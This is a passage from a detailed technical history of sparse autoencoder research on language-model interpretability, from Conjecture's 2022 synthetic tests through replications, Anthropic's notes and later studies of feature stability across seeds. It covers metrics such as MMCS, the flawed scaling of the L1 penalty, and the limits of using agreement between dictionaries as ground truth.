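The scores are almost the same, but one dictionary contains none of the features and the other contains two of the three. A middling average can mean that a dictionary has found all the features roughly or some of them exactly, so Tom Lieberum, commenting on behalf of a team that had discussed the report, asked to see the distribution of cosines behind the averages.

Even a dictionary of random directions scores above zero. In 256 dimensions, the best match for a planted feature among 512 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.19 by chance. Among 4,096 random directions, it is about 0.22.

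Conjecture's report acknowledges another weakness: MMCS doesn't penalize duplicates. A dictionary that contains every planted feature still scores 1 if it holds five copies of each, or hundreds of extra directions that match nothing. MMCS also ignores the encoder, so it can't show whether the right latents are active on a given data point or whether their activations are the right size (the L1 penalty makes them too small). The experiment therefore measured only the recovery of directions, which is half of the dictionary learning problem.

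### What the autoencoder recovered

With 512 latents, the autoencoder recovered the planted directions for values of α from around 0.03 to around 0.3, which correspond to λ between about 0.015 and 0.15 in the simpler form of the loss. Because the range is tenfold, a coarse search will find a good value.

With a weaker penalty, the reconstruction error could be low while the MMCS was poor. A dictionary made of 256 perpendicular axes, chosen without looking at the data, and their 256 opposites would fail in this way. It can reconstruct any vector exactly using non-negative amounts. As with the rotated triangle, only the L1 penalty distinguishes this dictionary from the true one, and the difference is much larger in 256 dimensions than in two. A typical data point contains five features with an average strength of one half, so the true directions reconstruct it with a total activation of about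 2.5. The arbitrary axes need about 16, because almost every axis has to contribute a little.

At the other extreme, a penalty that is too strong outweighs the benefit of reconstruction. Fewer and fewer latents activate, until none do.

The team then varied the size of the dictionary, since nobody studying a real network would know how many features to look for. Recovery was almost complete for dictionaries between one and eight times the true size (512 to 4,096 latents), although the score declined slowly as the dictionary grew. Larger dictionaries also needed larger values of α, so the two settings can't be tuned separately. On these data, overestimating the number of features did little harm to the directions recovered and mainly added computation. Underestimating it makes full recovery impossible, because there are fewer latents than features.

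### A variant with noise instead of a penalty

An appendix tests a denoising autoencoder as another way to produce sparse activity. The autoencoder receives a data point with random noise added and learns to output the clean version. A latent that responds only above some threshold passes on less of the noise, so training favours sparse activity even without an L1 penalty. A 2022 paper by Trenton Bricken and others had reported that networks trained this way learn sparse features.

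Denoising autoencoders also recovered the planted features when given the right amount of noise. The team had hoped that a little noise would widen the workable range of the L1 penalty α, but were surprised to find that the two settings barely affected each other. The workable range was narrower for noise than for α, and the MMCS was usually very slightly lower with noise, so they left it out of the main experiments. This comparison used simpler data, in which all features were equally common and no attempt was made to correlate them, so it doesn't show how well denoising autoencoders recover rare features.

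### Why the result surprised its authors

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had thought it quite possible that the autoencoder would learn directions that were good for reconstruction but had little to do with the planted features. A couple of other researchers working on the problem were also unsure.

In hindsight, they pointed to two pieces of theory. One is a proof in chapter 3 of Wright and Ma's textbook *High-Dimensional Data Analysis with Low-Dimensional Models*, which they summarised as showing that L1 minimisation can recover combinations of the true features. The other is work by Whittington and colleagues (2022) on disentangled representations, in which each unit of a network represents one underlying cause of the data. That work showed that autoencoders recover the true features under certain constraints, including sparsity and non-negative activations, both of which held here.

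The textbook result only partly explains the recovery. It comes from compressed sensing, where the directions are already known. An autoencoder has to learn them, starting from a matrix that contains none of them, and it estimates the amounts without a full search. The true dictionary's low L1 penalty explains why training would stay there once it arrived, but not why gradient descent gets there from an ordinary starting point, which was an experimental finding.

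Olshausen and Field had recovered known components long before, but with a slower search algorithm. The Conjecture team wanted to publicize that a simpler method was enough, at least on toy data.

### Choosing the settings without an answer key

The search for good settings relied on the MMCS, which can be computed only when the planted features are known. For a real network, researchers would need another way to choose the penalty and dictionary size. The team proposed three signs of good settings and tested each on the synthetic data, where they could check it. They wanted several in case an unexpected property of real activations made one unreliable.

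**Dead latents.** While a ReLU outputs zero, no gradient flows back through it, so a latent that stops responding to every data point can never recover. The team counted a latent as dead if it had not activated in the last 500 batches, or 128,000 data points. When there were no more latents than planted features, almost none died. Dead latents appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. The largest dictionary and strongest penalty that together produced no dead latents were 512 latents and an α of 0.177, in the middle of the range where recovery was best. In practice one would increase both settings until latents began to die, then return to the last values that produced no dead latents.

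The reasoning is that each latent is too useful to lose while features outnumber latents, whereas surplus latents have no features left to represent. But the pressure on surplus latents to die is weak. Two latents with exactly the same direction can share a feature without increasing the L1 penalty, and near duplicates increase it only slightly, as the calculation with the colour arrows showed. A dictionary could therefore be too large and still have few dead latents, if the surplus ones survive as duplicates.

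As α increased, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant over a range of values and then jumped. The final L1 loss also had a flat stretch before it fell to zero. The MMCS was high where these two flat ranges overlapped. The team called this flatness "loss stickiness". The autoencoder probably learns the same dictionary throughout the overlap, so a moderate change in the penalty has little effect.

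For a fixed dictionary size, this sign can be used without knowing the planted features. To cover all sizes at once, the team took the logarithm of each loss, standardised it, added the two together and looked for peaks in the sum. They admitted that the combined plot was difficult to use for choosing a dictionary size. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, called it cursed and asked whether one of the two losses would be enough. After the team published *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* in April 2023, Sharkey also called the combined measure cursed and said it would probably be better to examine the two losses separately. This sign had also made it harder to tell full recovery from partial recovery than the others had.

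Only one of the many possible dictionaries matches the planted features, so two autoencoders that have both found those features should have similar dictionaries. The team measured this similarity with the MMCS, using the smaller dictionary in place of the planted features.

They expected two dictionaries of the right size to agree almost perfectly. A dictionary of the right size should also agree almost perfectly with one that is too large, because the larger one contains the same features plus some dead latents, which don't affect the measure. If both are too large, agreement should be a little lower, since the surplus directions in the smaller dictionary have no counterpart in the other. They also expected lower agreement if one is too small, because it would have learned blends of features or only the most common ones. Agreement between each dictionary and all the larger ones should therefore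 peak at the true size, and they reported that it did.

*Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023), a step-by-step account written by a reader of the original, disputes this. In the published plot, agreement was high for a range of settings and appears highest for a dictionary half the true size, at an α of 0.18. The suggested explanation is that a small dictionary learns individual features, starting with the most common, rather than blends.

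The objection looks right. Suppose a dictionary with 256 latents has learned the 256 most common features exactly. It scores about 0.59 against all 512 planted features, because half of them have only a chance match. It scores 1 against a larger dictionary that contains all 512, because each of its directions has an exact match there. The prediction of lower agreement holds if a dictionary learns blends of features but not if it learns only the common ones, and the team had listed both outcomes under the same case. Blends were also unlikely on these data, because the planted features were nearly independent. Agreement between dictionaries can therefore show that a dictionary is too large, but it is a poor guide to whether one is too small.

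On the small language model, none of the three signs gave a clear answer.

### Objections to the synthetic data

Conjecture's report ends with a list of ways in which the planted data might differ from real activations, and readers added more. Lieberum's main complaint was that the report gave little reason for its assumptions. Without knowing which property of real activations each assumption was meant to imitate, nobody could say which was wrong. Lieberum suggested first looking at the distribution of activations in the language model's neurons. Sharkey thought this a good idea, but had been reluctant to copy the peculiarities of one type of layer, because the method ought to work on the residual stream too. The report's list already included one such peculiarity, that the neuron activations the team studied are usually positive, while directions drawn from a sphere have as many negative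 entries as positive ones.

Ryan Greenblatt asked why the team had placed the directions by hand instead of training a small network like those in *Toy Models of Superposition* and trying to recover the features from its hidden vectors. Elhage and colleagues had not run that test. Sharkey answered that the features in such networks end up about as far apart as they can get, and that random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly as far apart without the need to train another large matrix.

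The geometry supports this answer only in part. Lieberum pointed out that a trained network with two features per dimension would probably store them as antipodal pairs. Each feature in such a pair scores 1/2 on Elhage and colleagues' measure of dimensionality, while a random direction in these data scores about 1/3 because it overlaps slightly with all the others. A ReLU also removes the overlap within an antipodal pair, but it doesn't remove positive overlaps, which make up about half of those between random directions. At this ratio, hand-placed directions probably made the autoencoder's task harder than learned ones would have. Lieberum had at first assumed that the planted data contained antipodal pairs, and became less sure of the objection after noticing that they did not. Greenblatt also proposed training a network that computes with features in superposition and then decoding it.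 This would have been a more demanding test, and Sharkey welcomed it as a middle ground between toy data and language models.

Steiner and Lieberum both thought that two features per dimension was too few. With random directions, the typical size of a false reading depends on how many features are active, not how many exist, so adding features increases interference only slowly. For 100,000 features in 256 dimensions, the estimate of how many can be active at once falls from 5.1 to 2.8. Rarity might be the greater difficulty, because if five of 100,000 features are active at a time, each appears on average once in 20,000 data points.

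Another reader proposed training the autoencoder on data that clearly do not contain many features, such as a mixture of a dozen Gaussian clusters or random points in a square. If it still produced a large, convincing dictionary, its output on a real network would be hard to trust. Sharkey was curious about the result, but every synthetic dataset in the report was built from sparse features, so none could reveal such false positives.

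The table sets the main assumptions beside the objections and the replies.

| Assumption in the planted data | Objection | Reply or proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature's strength ranges from 0 to 1 | Greenblatt: a trained network has no particular reason to keep its features on one scale | Sharkey: there was no principled reason for it; typical strength could be made to decay across features |
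| Random directions, placed by hand | Greenblatt: directions learned by a network would be more realistic | Sharkey: random directions are a cheap approximation; less confident in them after the comments |
| Two features per dimension | Steiner: too few; Lieberum: a very favourable ratio | Sharkey: real networks surely have stronger interference, which probably explains much of the mismatch with the language model |
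| No noise | A reader: real activations are probably noisy, and fitting the noise can use up many latents | Sharkey: noise may be a problem, especially with too little training data; the report suggests adding noise vectors |
| One fixed direction per feature | The report itself: a real feature may be spread over a range of directions | The report: add random jitter to the planted directions |
| Correlated probabilities, separate coin tosses | A reader: given the probabilities, one feature's presence carries no information about another's | Sharkey: correct, and features in language models almost certainly do activate together |

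## December 2022 to June 2023: other teams repeat and extend the synthetic tests

When Conjecture published its result, a team at Anthropic was already running the same kind of experiments. Tristan Hume, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, commented on the report that the team had been training autoencoders by gradient descent to find sparse codes for activations and was trying to make the technique more robust. The team's synthetic data did not include the unequal frequencies and correlations that Conjecture had tried to include in its own data, though Conjecture's features were nearly independent too.

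Anthropic's team had made several other choices differently. It scored recovery by the length of the difference between a planted vector and a learned one. This measure reflects the vectors' lengths as well as their directions but, unlike a cosine, has no natural top score. The team started training with directions computed from the activations by a method resembling PCA, whereas Conjecture started with perpendicular ones. To judge the size of the dictionary, Anthropic's team looked for an elbow, a point where the loss abruptly stops improving. Hume wrote that synthetic data gave clear elbows but real data had so far given none.

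The two teams had some contact, as Trenton Bricken, later the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, commented on a draft of Conjecture's report. But Anthropic had begun separately, with its own code and data, so its work was the most independent check of the period. It was also the least documented, since Hume's comment gives no recovery scores.

### Eight features per dimension

Several readers had objected that two planted features per dimension was too easy. In January and February 2023 the original team ran a harder version, which Sharkey, Braun and Millidge presented as slides in *Minor sparse coding update*. They kept 512 planted features but used data with only 64 dimensions, so there were eight features per dimension.

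They also made feature frequency follow a power law instead of an exponential decay. Under an exponential decay, each feature is rarer than the one before it by the same factor, so the last features can become extremely rare. A power law falls steeply at first and then flattens. With an exponent of 1, for instance, the second feature is half as common as the first, but it takes another 256 features to reach one half as common as the 256th.

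Reducing the space to 64 dimensions doubles the typical overlap between two random directions, from a cosine of 0.06 to 0.125. The slides omit the number of features active at once. If it was still five, testing for an absent feature with a dot product would typically give a false reading of about 0.16, up from 0.08. The rough limit used earlier for simultaneous features, d/(8 ln n), falls from 5.1 to 1.3. The smaller space also raises the MMCS that a random dictionary gets by chance. With 512 random directions in 64 dimensions, the best match for a planted feature has a cosine of about 0.37, compared with 0.19 in the first run, so a given MMCS is weaker evidence that the dictionary has found the planted features.

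The slides show the MMCS as a colour map, with one colour for settings that recovered the planted features and another for settings that did not. They give no numbers, so it is hard to say how much recovery suffered. The team stopped using loss stickiness to choose the settings and kept the other two signs, dead latents and agreement between dictionaries. It planned to go beyond eight features per dimension and to replace its grid search over penalties and dictionary sizes with Bayesian optimisation.

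Pierre Peigné, a researcher on the training programme SERI MATS, meanwhile found a better starting point for the autoencoder by setting its initial weights to a sample of data points instead of arbitrary directions. A data point made of five equally strong features has a cosine of about 0.45 with each of them, more than a random direction is likely to have with any feature. According to a reply under *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, the MMCS starts higher and early recovery is much faster, though training from other starting points also reaches full recovery. The reply includes an untested guess that this method finds the common features first because they are in more of the sampled points.

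### The open-code replication

On 2 June 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith published *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Toy Models* with code that anyone could use, unlike Conjecture's. They repeated three of the original measurements across penalties and dictionary sizes: the MMCS with the planted features, the number of dead latents, and the agreement between each dictionary and the larger ones.

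Cunningham and Smith had help from the people whose work they were checking. Sharkey answered their questions, and Peigné provided some of the code that generated the data. The original team had listed Peigné's work on initialisation among its own completed steps. Cunningham and Smith also credited replications by Bricken at Anthropic and, most recently, by Adam Shai.

Cunningham and Smith wrote their own code, so a bug in Conjecture's autoencoder is no longer a plausible explanation for the result. But they generated their data the same way and used the same score. If that method made the problem unrealistically easy, for example by leaving the features nearly independent, a replication would be just as easy. Anthropic's data shared that weakness. By June 2023 there was good evidence that a sparse autoencoder can recover independent features with fixed directions, but hardly any evidence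 about other kinds of feature.

The open code also let other people change the experiment. Cunningham and Smith planned to move to small transformers next, then to larger models, and to use a language model to judge whether the learned directions were easier to interpret than neurons. Sharkey supervised the project that followed.

### Why the original plots had diagonal bands

Conjecture had found that larger dictionaries needed a larger penalty α. When the team plotted recovery against dictionary size and α on logarithmic scales, the edge of the region where the penalty was too strong ran diagonally.

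Charlie Steiner was suspicious of such a clean pattern within days of publication. Adding useless directions to a dictionary doesn't change how much the reconstruction gets worse when a useful one stops activating, so it was unclear why the penalty at which this happens should depend on the dictionary's size. Steiner asked whether the loss was being scaled by the number of dimensions somewhere.

Conjecture had deliberately divided the L1 term by the number of latents in the dictionary. Sharkey explained that this would keep the sparsity term from changing wildly relative to the reconstruction error as the dictionary grew. Sharkey had left the division out of the written description and corrected the omission.

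That reasoning does not hold with planted features, because the data determine the total activation and a larger dictionary should not increase it. The correct dictionary rebuilds a typical point in the original data with a total activation of about 2.5, and adding thousands of latents that never activate would not change that. Dividing by the number of latents therefore weakens the penalty for no reason.

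Two dictionary sizes show how much weaker. In the simpler form of the loss, the penalty for d dimensions and m latents is λ = αd/m. For data with 256 dimensions and α = 0.1,

512 latents: λ = 0.1 × 256/512 = 0.05

4,096 latents: λ = 0.1 × 256/4,096 = 0.00625

The larger dictionary faces an eighth of the penalty. To restore λ to 0.05, α must rise to 0.8.

The same formula accounts for the diagonal edge. Suppose one feature is active with strength a, and one latent has exactly its direction. The latent's activation c should minimise (a − c)² + λc. Setting the derivative to zero gives c = a − λ/2, so the latent is inactive whenever a is at most λ/2. Since no planted feature has a strength above 1, no feature that appears alone activates its latent once λ reaches 2, which corresponds to α = 2m/d.

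| | 512 latents | 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| λ when α = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.00625 |
| α needed for λ = 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| α at which a lone feature of strength 1 is lost | 4 | 32 |

Taking logarithms of α = λm/d gives log α = log m + log(λ/d), so any fixed λ is a diagonal line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Making the dictionary eight times larger raises every threshold eightfold. Without the division, the diagonals become level, and the same penalty can work for dictionaries of very different sizes.

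Sharkey later called the division "pretty silly" and recalled that Smith had identified the problem while working on the follow-up project. Steiner had found the cause in December, but Sharkey did not accept that it was a mistake until others had tried to use the method.

The main result still holds, because at a fixed size of 512 latents, dividing by 512 only changes the units of α. The experiment on dictionary size is harder to interpret, because Conjecture held α at 0.1 while increasing the number of latents, which also weakened the penalty. The weaker penalty may explain at least part of the slow decline in recovery for larger dictionaries. If so, overestimating the number of features does even less harm on these data than it appears to in the original plot.

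### Choosing the dictionary with the shortest description

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Bricken and five colleagues tried a different way to find the right number of features. The collection consists of informal notes, and its results are meant to be treated like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The researchers worried that a dictionary with too many directions would split one true feature into several parts, a mistake that reconstruction error does not reveal. They also thought that nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature. To solve both problems, they proposed defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activations.

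To make "simplest" exact, they wrote the matrix of activation vectors as A = SD, where D holds the dictionary's directions and S the amounts. They then measured how much information it takes to write down S and D. For each matrix, they sorted the entries into a histogram with 100 bins, whose range was set by the largest entry across all the experiments. An entry in a bin that contains a fraction p of the entries has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits, so common values take fewer bits than rare ones. The "total information" is the sum of the surprisals over all entries of both matrices.

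An invented example shows why this might single out the right dictionary. Suppose there are 64 features in 32 dimensions, three are active at a time, and nonzero amounts are spread evenly over 99 of the bins. With the correct dictionary, each data point needs 64 numbers, nearly all zero. Recording which three are nonzero takes about 17 bits and recording their sizes takes about 20, for a total of about 37. A dictionary of 32 perpendicular axes has half as many directions, but almost all of its 32 numbers are nonzero and take up to 6.6 bits each, or about 210 in total. A dictionary of 128 directions that contains the correct 64 and never uses the rest takes about 40 bits per data point, because even a predictable zero takes a fraction of a bit to record. The extra directions must also be written down once in D.

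For the test, Bricken and colleagues generated sparse vectors with a fixed number of nonzero entries and projected them at random into 32 dimensions. They used essentially the method of optimal directions rather than an autoencoder. This algorithm alternates between two steps. It first fixes the dictionary and finds the code for each vector by LASSO, a regression that minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty. It then fixes the codes and computes the dictionary that gives the lowest squared error. They repeated this for many penalties and dictionary sizes, and plotted each solution's mean squared error against its total information.

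The solutions "bounced" when the dictionary reached the true number of features. For any given amount of information, a dictionary of the correct size had the lowest error. These solutions also had the best MMCS. Total information can be computed without knowing the planted features, so it appeared to offer a way to find the right dictionary size on real data, as Conjecture's three signs had been meant to do. Bricken and colleagues wrote that a similar bounce in a real network would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find.

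In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues reported that total information was not a usable guide to interpretability on the activations of a one-layer language model. It did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, or even how sparse their activations were. Some autoencoders with hundreds of latents active on each token had lower total information than much sparser ones, because the denser autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately. The layer had only 512 neurons, so a description with hundreds of active latents is hardly simpler than the original vector.

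The synthetic data had probably made the measure look better than it was. Each data point was an exact sum of a few directions, so the correct dictionary could be both sparse and accurate. If real activations contain anything that a few directions cannot express, greater accuracy requires a less sparse code, and the measure can favour a dense code that captures the remainder. The bounce showed that total information finds the right number of directions when there is one, but not what it does when there isn't.

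Anthropic had already found similar evidence in image classifiers. Before turning to language models, the team applied several dictionary learning algorithms to small networks, with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that many of the directions were easy to interpret, and that several often stood for different ways of drawing the same digit. The directions also affected the output in ways that made sense. For example, a direction for zeros made the network more likely to answer "0".

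However, the reconstruction error showed no elbow as the team varied either the sparsity or the number of directions. A low error required either about as many directions as there were images or many active directions per image. The directions' interpretability and their effects on the output could not show whether they were the network's features or clusters of similar drawings.

After total information failed, Bricken and colleagues relied on several weaker guides: reading what activated each latent, counting how often latents were active, and measuring the reconstruction error. They also kept using toy models with known features, which they called "crucial to our early progress". They found in those toy models that the bias terms mattered a good deal, so their autoencoder subtracted a learned vector from each input before encoding it and added the same vector back after decoding. Conjecture's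 autoencoder had a bias only in the encoder.

### Autoencoders or stronger solvers

The total information experiment used a classical algorithm, and Anthropic had not yet settled on autoencoders. In "Dictionary Learning Worries", another of the May 2023 notes, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah argued that standard dictionary learning might solve a subtly different problem from the one they cared about. A method can find a sparse description of the activations without finding the features the network uses. They thought this was a reason to prefer an autoencoder like Conjecture's, which seemed more likely to find only true features.

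Bricken and colleagues stated the worry more sharply in October, when they wrote that classical methods might be "too strong". The planted data from December 2022 can illustrate this. In that data, interference kept a single dot product from reliably detecting a feature present at a strength of only 0.1. But an iterative solver that knows the dictionary can work out the stronger features, subtract them, and recover the weak feature at exactly 0.1 from what remains.

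A network's next layer has no such procedure. If a feature were always this weak, a solver might add it to the dictionary even though the next layer could not read it. An autoencoder's encoder works much like such a layer, so the autoencoder would probably miss the feature too, which would be the right result for interpretability. The argument is weaker for networks with many layers, since several layers together can perform computations that a single layer can't.

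Bricken and colleagues reported that classical methods had also shown "significant issues with overfitting". They did not elaborate, but the reason may be that a classical solver chooses a new set of amounts for every activation vector, so it can fit chance details of that vector. An autoencoder has less freedom to do this because it must use the same encoder weights for every vector.

However, Anthropic had found autoencoders more fragile and more sensitive to their settings than the classical methods, and Henighan and Olah considered this a significant drawback. They wanted a method that trained as reliably as the classical ones but found only true features. They also worried that correlated features would be harder to separate with either approach. Neither Anthropic's synthetic tests nor Conjecture's had examined this problem.

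Later work has weakened the other argument for autoencoders, that classical algorithms are too slow. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab returned to k-SVD, the algorithm that Arora and colleagues had used on word vectors, and made it about 10,000 times faster. Their version learns a dictionary for a language model's activations in eight minutes, and they estimate that a simple implementation would need more than 30 days. On SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, it was competitive on all six measures, including reconstruction, the detection of known concepts and the separation of correlated ones. The researchers suggest that two such different methods may score alike because both are close to the best possible result.

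They worked with millions of activation vectors, though, compared with the 8 billion in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Their result also leaves open the worry about excessive strength, because testing whether a direction matches a concept people recognise cannot show whether the network's next layer can read that direction.

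## December 2022 to July 2023: from planted features to very small language models

In the second half of its December 2022 report, Conjecture turned from planted features to a real network. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge trained a six-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream on Wikipedia, then ran sparse autoencoders on the activations of its MLPs, the blocks of neurons inside each layer. They judged the results by the three signs they had tried on planted data: dead latents, flat stretches in the loss, and agreement between dictionaries of different sizes.

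Plots of these signs looked quite different for the planted data and the network's activations. They should have looked much the same if the planted data resembled the activations. With the network's activations, no latents died, even in the largest dictionaries, and the loss had no clear peaks to mark the best settings. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained different directions, apart from a faint band of better agreement that may have continued past the largest size tested.

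### The estimate of 100,000 features

On the planted data, latents had started to die once they outnumbered the features. If the same was true of the network, the lack of dead latents meant that it had more features than the largest dictionary had latents. The team estimated that it had over 100,000 features, or roughly 400 per dimension of the residual stream, but called the evidence very weak. It also warned that, if the ratio was right, extracting a large model's features might cost more than training the model.

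Latents could have survived for other reasons. Surplus ones can persist as duplicates. The mistaken division of the L1 penalty by dictionary size also helped them survive. For the same α, the penalty on a latent in a dictionary of 100,000 is about a two-hundredth of what it would be in a dictionary of 512. Latents also die during training, so an autoencoder that stops training early may have fewer dead ones. Sharkey later regretted giving a specific number, because many people seemed to read too much into it despite the caveats.

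The team suggested that the planted data might have been flawed, and that the autoencoders' directions might still have been changing when training ended, even though the losses had nearly levelled off.

### Smaller models

Sharkey and colleagues shrank the network for their April 2023 update. It still had six layers, but the residual stream had only 16 dimensions and each MLP had 64 neurons. The plots for its third layer looked much more like those for planted data. The team very tentatively estimated that the layer had 512 to 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per neuron. After labelling a sample, it estimated that about 600 latents had a single, easily named meaning.

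The labels include the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", commas after numbers, Greek letters, and the 9 in dates such as 19xx. The team marked six of the 31 latents in a random sample as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic. Several other labels combine unrelated things, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im". Most of the labels describe a particular token or a small group of tokens, about as much as one could expect from so small a model. The team had not yet compared the latents with neurons or random directions, so the labels were not evidence that the autoencoder had improved on either.

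The team suspected that the December autoencoders had been severely undertrained. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the team had changed several things at once. The network was sixteen times narrower, and the planted data now had eight features per dimension, with frequencies that followed a power law. Any of these changes could have brought the plots closer together.

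When Cunningham and Smith published their replication of the toy experiments in June 2023, they wrote that the method struggled on real models but looked promising for extremely small ones. Two weeks later they reported on a small model of their own, with six layers, a 32-dimensional residual stream and 128 neurons in each MLP. Longer training increased the agreement between the dictionaries learned from this model, but so slowly that they could not tell whether the dictionaries would ever fully converge.

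### Two clusters of directions

Cunningham and Smith looked at the individual scores as well as their average, as Lieberum had asked Conjecture to do. For each direction in a smaller dictionary, they computed its cosine similarity with the closest direction in a larger one. The scores fell into two clusters, one near 1 and one near 0.3, which could not be seen from the average.

The cluster near 0.3 is what chance would produce. By a rough calculation, the best match for a random direction among 8,192 others in 128 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.33. A follow-up post, *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, compared the low-scoring directions with sets of random vectors and found almost the same distribution. It did not establish whether the low-scoring latents were dead, were fitting noise, or represented real features that the larger dictionary had missed.

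More than 90% of the directions in a dictionary of 256 had a close match in the larger dictionary, but fewer than 25% did in a dictionary of 4,096. The number of matched directions still rose, from at least 230 to at most about 1,000. Sixteen times as many latents therefore gave at most about four and a half times as many matched directions.

Were these directions just the network's neurons under another name? Cunningham and Smith tested this by calculating how many neurons each direction effectively involves. If pᵢ is neuron i's share of the total absolute weight in a direction, the effective number is

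1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₁₂₈²)

This gives 1 for a single neuron and 128 for a perfectly even spread. Random directions averaged 82, learned directions that recurred averaged 85, and learned directions that did not recur averaged 83. With two exceptions, the learned directions were spread over the neurons at least as widely as random directions, although some accounts of superposition predict that a feature should use only a few neurons.

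### Reading and scoring the latents

In July 2023 Smith moved to Pythia-70M, a language model trained by the open research group EleutherAI. Each of its MLPs has 2,048 neurons. Smith's main claim is in the title of the post, *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*. Smith expected that sparse autoencoders could eventually learn between 8,000 and 16,000 features from the layer studied.

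Smith examined one latent with tests that go well beyond reading the examples that activate it most. The latent responds to dollar signs in LaTeX, a typesetting language that uses them to mark formulas, but hardly at all to the one in "$100 billion tariff". Adding the word "sold" to the context sharply reduced its activation. Smith then put each token in the vocabulary in front of the phrase "for all $". Only 97 tokens lowered the activation, and those that lowered it most were related to money. Subtracting the latent's direction from the network's activations changed the network's predictions only for tokens related to LaTeX.

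But this was only one latent, and Smith had picked it partly because a second dictionary had a latent with nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.99). Smith spent about two minutes on each of the 70 latents with the highest agreement between dictionaries, so the figure of over 600 is presumably based more on that agreement than on reading what the latents responded to. Most latents with low agreement were dead, and the live ones generally seemed more polysemantic. However, after training other dictionaries on more data, Smith found more latents that seemed meaningful even though a second dictionary lacked them.

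The project's next post, *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, used a method from OpenAI to score how interpretable latents are, instead of judging this by reading. GPT-4 is given five pieces of text that strongly activate a latent and writes an explanation of the latent. GPT-3.5 then uses the explanation to predict the latent's activation on each token of ten other pieces, five chosen for high activation and five at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

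For one of Pythia-70M's MLPs, the latents scored higher than neurons, random directions, and the directions from PCA and independent component analysis. With their bias removed, the latents still scored higher than neurons and random directions, so the advantage came at least partly from the latents' directions. Because the dictionary had 2,048 latents for 2,048 neurons, the experiment could show that the latents' directions were easier to explain than neurons, but not that there were more features than dimensions.

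On the residual stream, the latents scored no higher than the stream's own axes. The team attributed this to axes that stay highly active throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers. An explanation like "numeric values" separates such passages from random ones and so gets a high correlation, even if it predicts nothing about individual tokens. When the team scored the two kinds of text separately, the latents scored higher than every alternative on both. This account is reasonable, but it sets aside the combined score, which OpenAI treats as its main measure.

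Latents that recurred in another dictionary scored higher than the rest. This might mean that agreement between dictionaries helps identify real features. The post also suggested another reason, that dictionaries agree most on simple, very common things, such as the word "a".

### Many ways to be wrong

All of these studies used agreement as a substitute for ground truth. Conjecture justified this by arguing that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, and Smith gave the same reason for calling a recurring direction a "real" feature.

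The argument rules out accidental errors. If a direction depended on where training started, a second run would be very unlikely to find it again. Chance gives a cosine of about 0.33, so with a cosine of 0.99, something common to both runs must have determined the direction.

However, the two runs share more than the network's features. They use the same kind of autoencoder, the same loss and usually the same data, so errors that come from any of these will recur. PCA is an extreme case. It always gives the same directions on the same data, so its runs agree perfectly, but on Conjecture's planted data it could return at most 256 perpendicular directions, although there were 512 features.

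Two autoencoder runs can also learn the same wrong direction. If the red and green arrows always occur together at equal strength, the L1 penalty favours a single latent for the pair, 60 degrees from each. Every run that minimises the loss will learn that direction, so two such runs will agree perfectly, even though the direction's cosine with either planted arrow is only 0.5.

High agreement therefore shows that the data and the method together determine a direction. Finding out whether the network uses that direction requires other evidence, such as how the network's output changes when a researcher removes the direction.

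### Whether different seeds agree

The argument also assumes that good dictionaries agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets an autoencoder's initial weights. They paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one to maximise average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. This standard is generous, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

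Even so, only 42% of latents were shared between two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, trained on an MLP of Pythia-160M. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia model, and about 35% of the latents in any one of the nine had no counterpart in the other eight. The best-fitting curve for their results levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would still have no counterpart if more autoencoders were trained.

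Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where the latent was active. Its closest available partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. So at least some of the low cluster from 2023 may have been neither dead nor noise. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

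In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found less instability in a much larger set of runs, with 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent's direction reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, again with a threshold of 0.7. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing four unstable latents did less damage to the reconstruction, and to GPT-2's predictions, than removing one stable latent.

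These runs also bear on the suspicion that undertraining caused the mismatch in 2022. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million tokens to 10 billion, the share of unstable latents fell at first but then levelled off at about 8%. More training helps, as Cunningham and Smith had found, but it does not make every latent stable.

### Consistency as a standard

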